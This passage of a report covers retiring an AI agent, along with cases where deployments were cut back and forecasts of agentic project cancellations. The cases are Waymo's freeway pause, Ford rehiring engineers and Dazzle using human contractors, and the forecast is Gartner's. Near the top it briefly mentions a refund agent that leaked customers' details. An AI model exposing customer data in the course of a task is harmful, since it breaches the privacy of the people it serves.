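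These requirements conflict when applied to logs. An auditor may need the refund agent's logs to find out which customers' details it leaked, but the logs may contain those same details. Before the shutdown, the shop should decide which records it has to keep and for how long, move them to storage that only investigators can open, and delete the remaining copies. It should also ask the model provider and any other vendors what they have kept, because deleting the agent's account may not delete their data.

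The standard binds Australian agencies, not shops, but its criteria make a good checklist. A week after retiring the agent, the shop could also try its old credentials and look for activity under the agent's name. Any successful login would mean the retirement was incomplete.

### Deployments that companies have cut back

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles reduced Waymo's deployment of driverless cars by barring them from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and the department found that the problem had persisted despite Waymo's corrective steps.

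The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered these rides in only five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo said testing with trained specialists would continue.

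Waymo could withdraw from freeways quickly partly because it could separate them from the rest of its service. Driverless cars differ from office agents in many ways, including having a regulator that can restrict them, but the refund agent needs similar divisions. If the shop can turn off refunds for misdelivered parcels without affecting those for late ones, it can respond to a fault without shutting down the whole agent. Events since May also show that a fix that seems to work may not last, so the shop should keep testing for a fault after it restores the agent's role.

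Ford made one of the larger reversals among ordinary businesses in 2026. Illingworth writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026) that Ford had spent years handing quality checks to automated systems and had let go of the experienced engineers who used to do them. In June it brought 350 engineers, some of them former employees, back to quality work. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that AI and its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

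Ford's systems may not have chosen their own steps, as agents do, so the case is better evidence about replacing people than about agents. Ford came first among mainstream brands in an industry survey of initial quality in the same week as Poon's remarks, but if the engineers returned only in June, the survey was too early to reflect their work. The case still shows that ending an automated process can require people the company no longer employs. A shop whose staff still handle some requests will find it easier to withdraw its agent.

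Dazzle AI, a start-up that makes personal assistants, has taken a smaller step. In *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), Dazzle's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, says that leading models are good at finding home-repair services but may fail when they have to book and schedule work on a roof. Dazzle uses the models to find candidates and passes certain tasks to human contractors.

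That reduces what the agent does alone, though Dazzle may never have let it make all such bookings without help. The division makes sense because a bad list of roofers does the customer little harm, while a mistaken booking commits someone to turn up. Part of the report's evidence comes from the head of Duckbill, which sells companies like Dazzle access to human contractors.

AI companies have scaled back their own use of AI after specific incidents. For example, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model, and Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the live web. Documented cases of an ordinary company withdrawing an agent for failing a planned review are much harder to find, perhaps because companies have little reason to publicise them.

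### Gartner's forecast

In June 2025 Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. With about a year left, the evidence is too weak to say whether the forecast will prove right.

The nearest figure comes from a survey by the vendor CambrianEdge.ai. ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) reports that 18% of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives after quality failures and problems with adoption. The survey covered all kinds of AI and counted organisations, while Gartner's forecast counts projects. A company that dropped one project out of 20 would count the same in the survey as one that dropped all of them. "Rolled back" may also include projects that continue on a smaller scale, which Gartner would presumably not count as cancelled.

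The same survey suggests that many companies would struggle to make a well-founded decision. About 62% had no defined process for reviewing AI-generated work, so they may not know how often it is wrong. Over 80% reported no meaningful productivity improvement. This fits Gartner's warning about unclear value, though a company without a baseline might miss a real improvement.

Other evidence suggests delays and continued growth more than mass cancellation. Apono found that security concerns were delaying or narrowing some agent projects, while McKinsey found that more large organisations were scaling agents than a year earlier. The forecast could still be right, because companies can cancel many projects while starting even more.

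A high cancellation rate wouldn't necessarily mean agents had failed. A company that tries ten agents in sandboxes and keeps the best six has cancelled 40% of its projects, probably at little cost. Cancelling the same four after staff and other systems have come to depend on them would cost much more. Gartner's percentage doesn't distinguish between early and late cancellations. Even an accurate count at the end of 2027 would need to include when each company stopped and what it had to undo.
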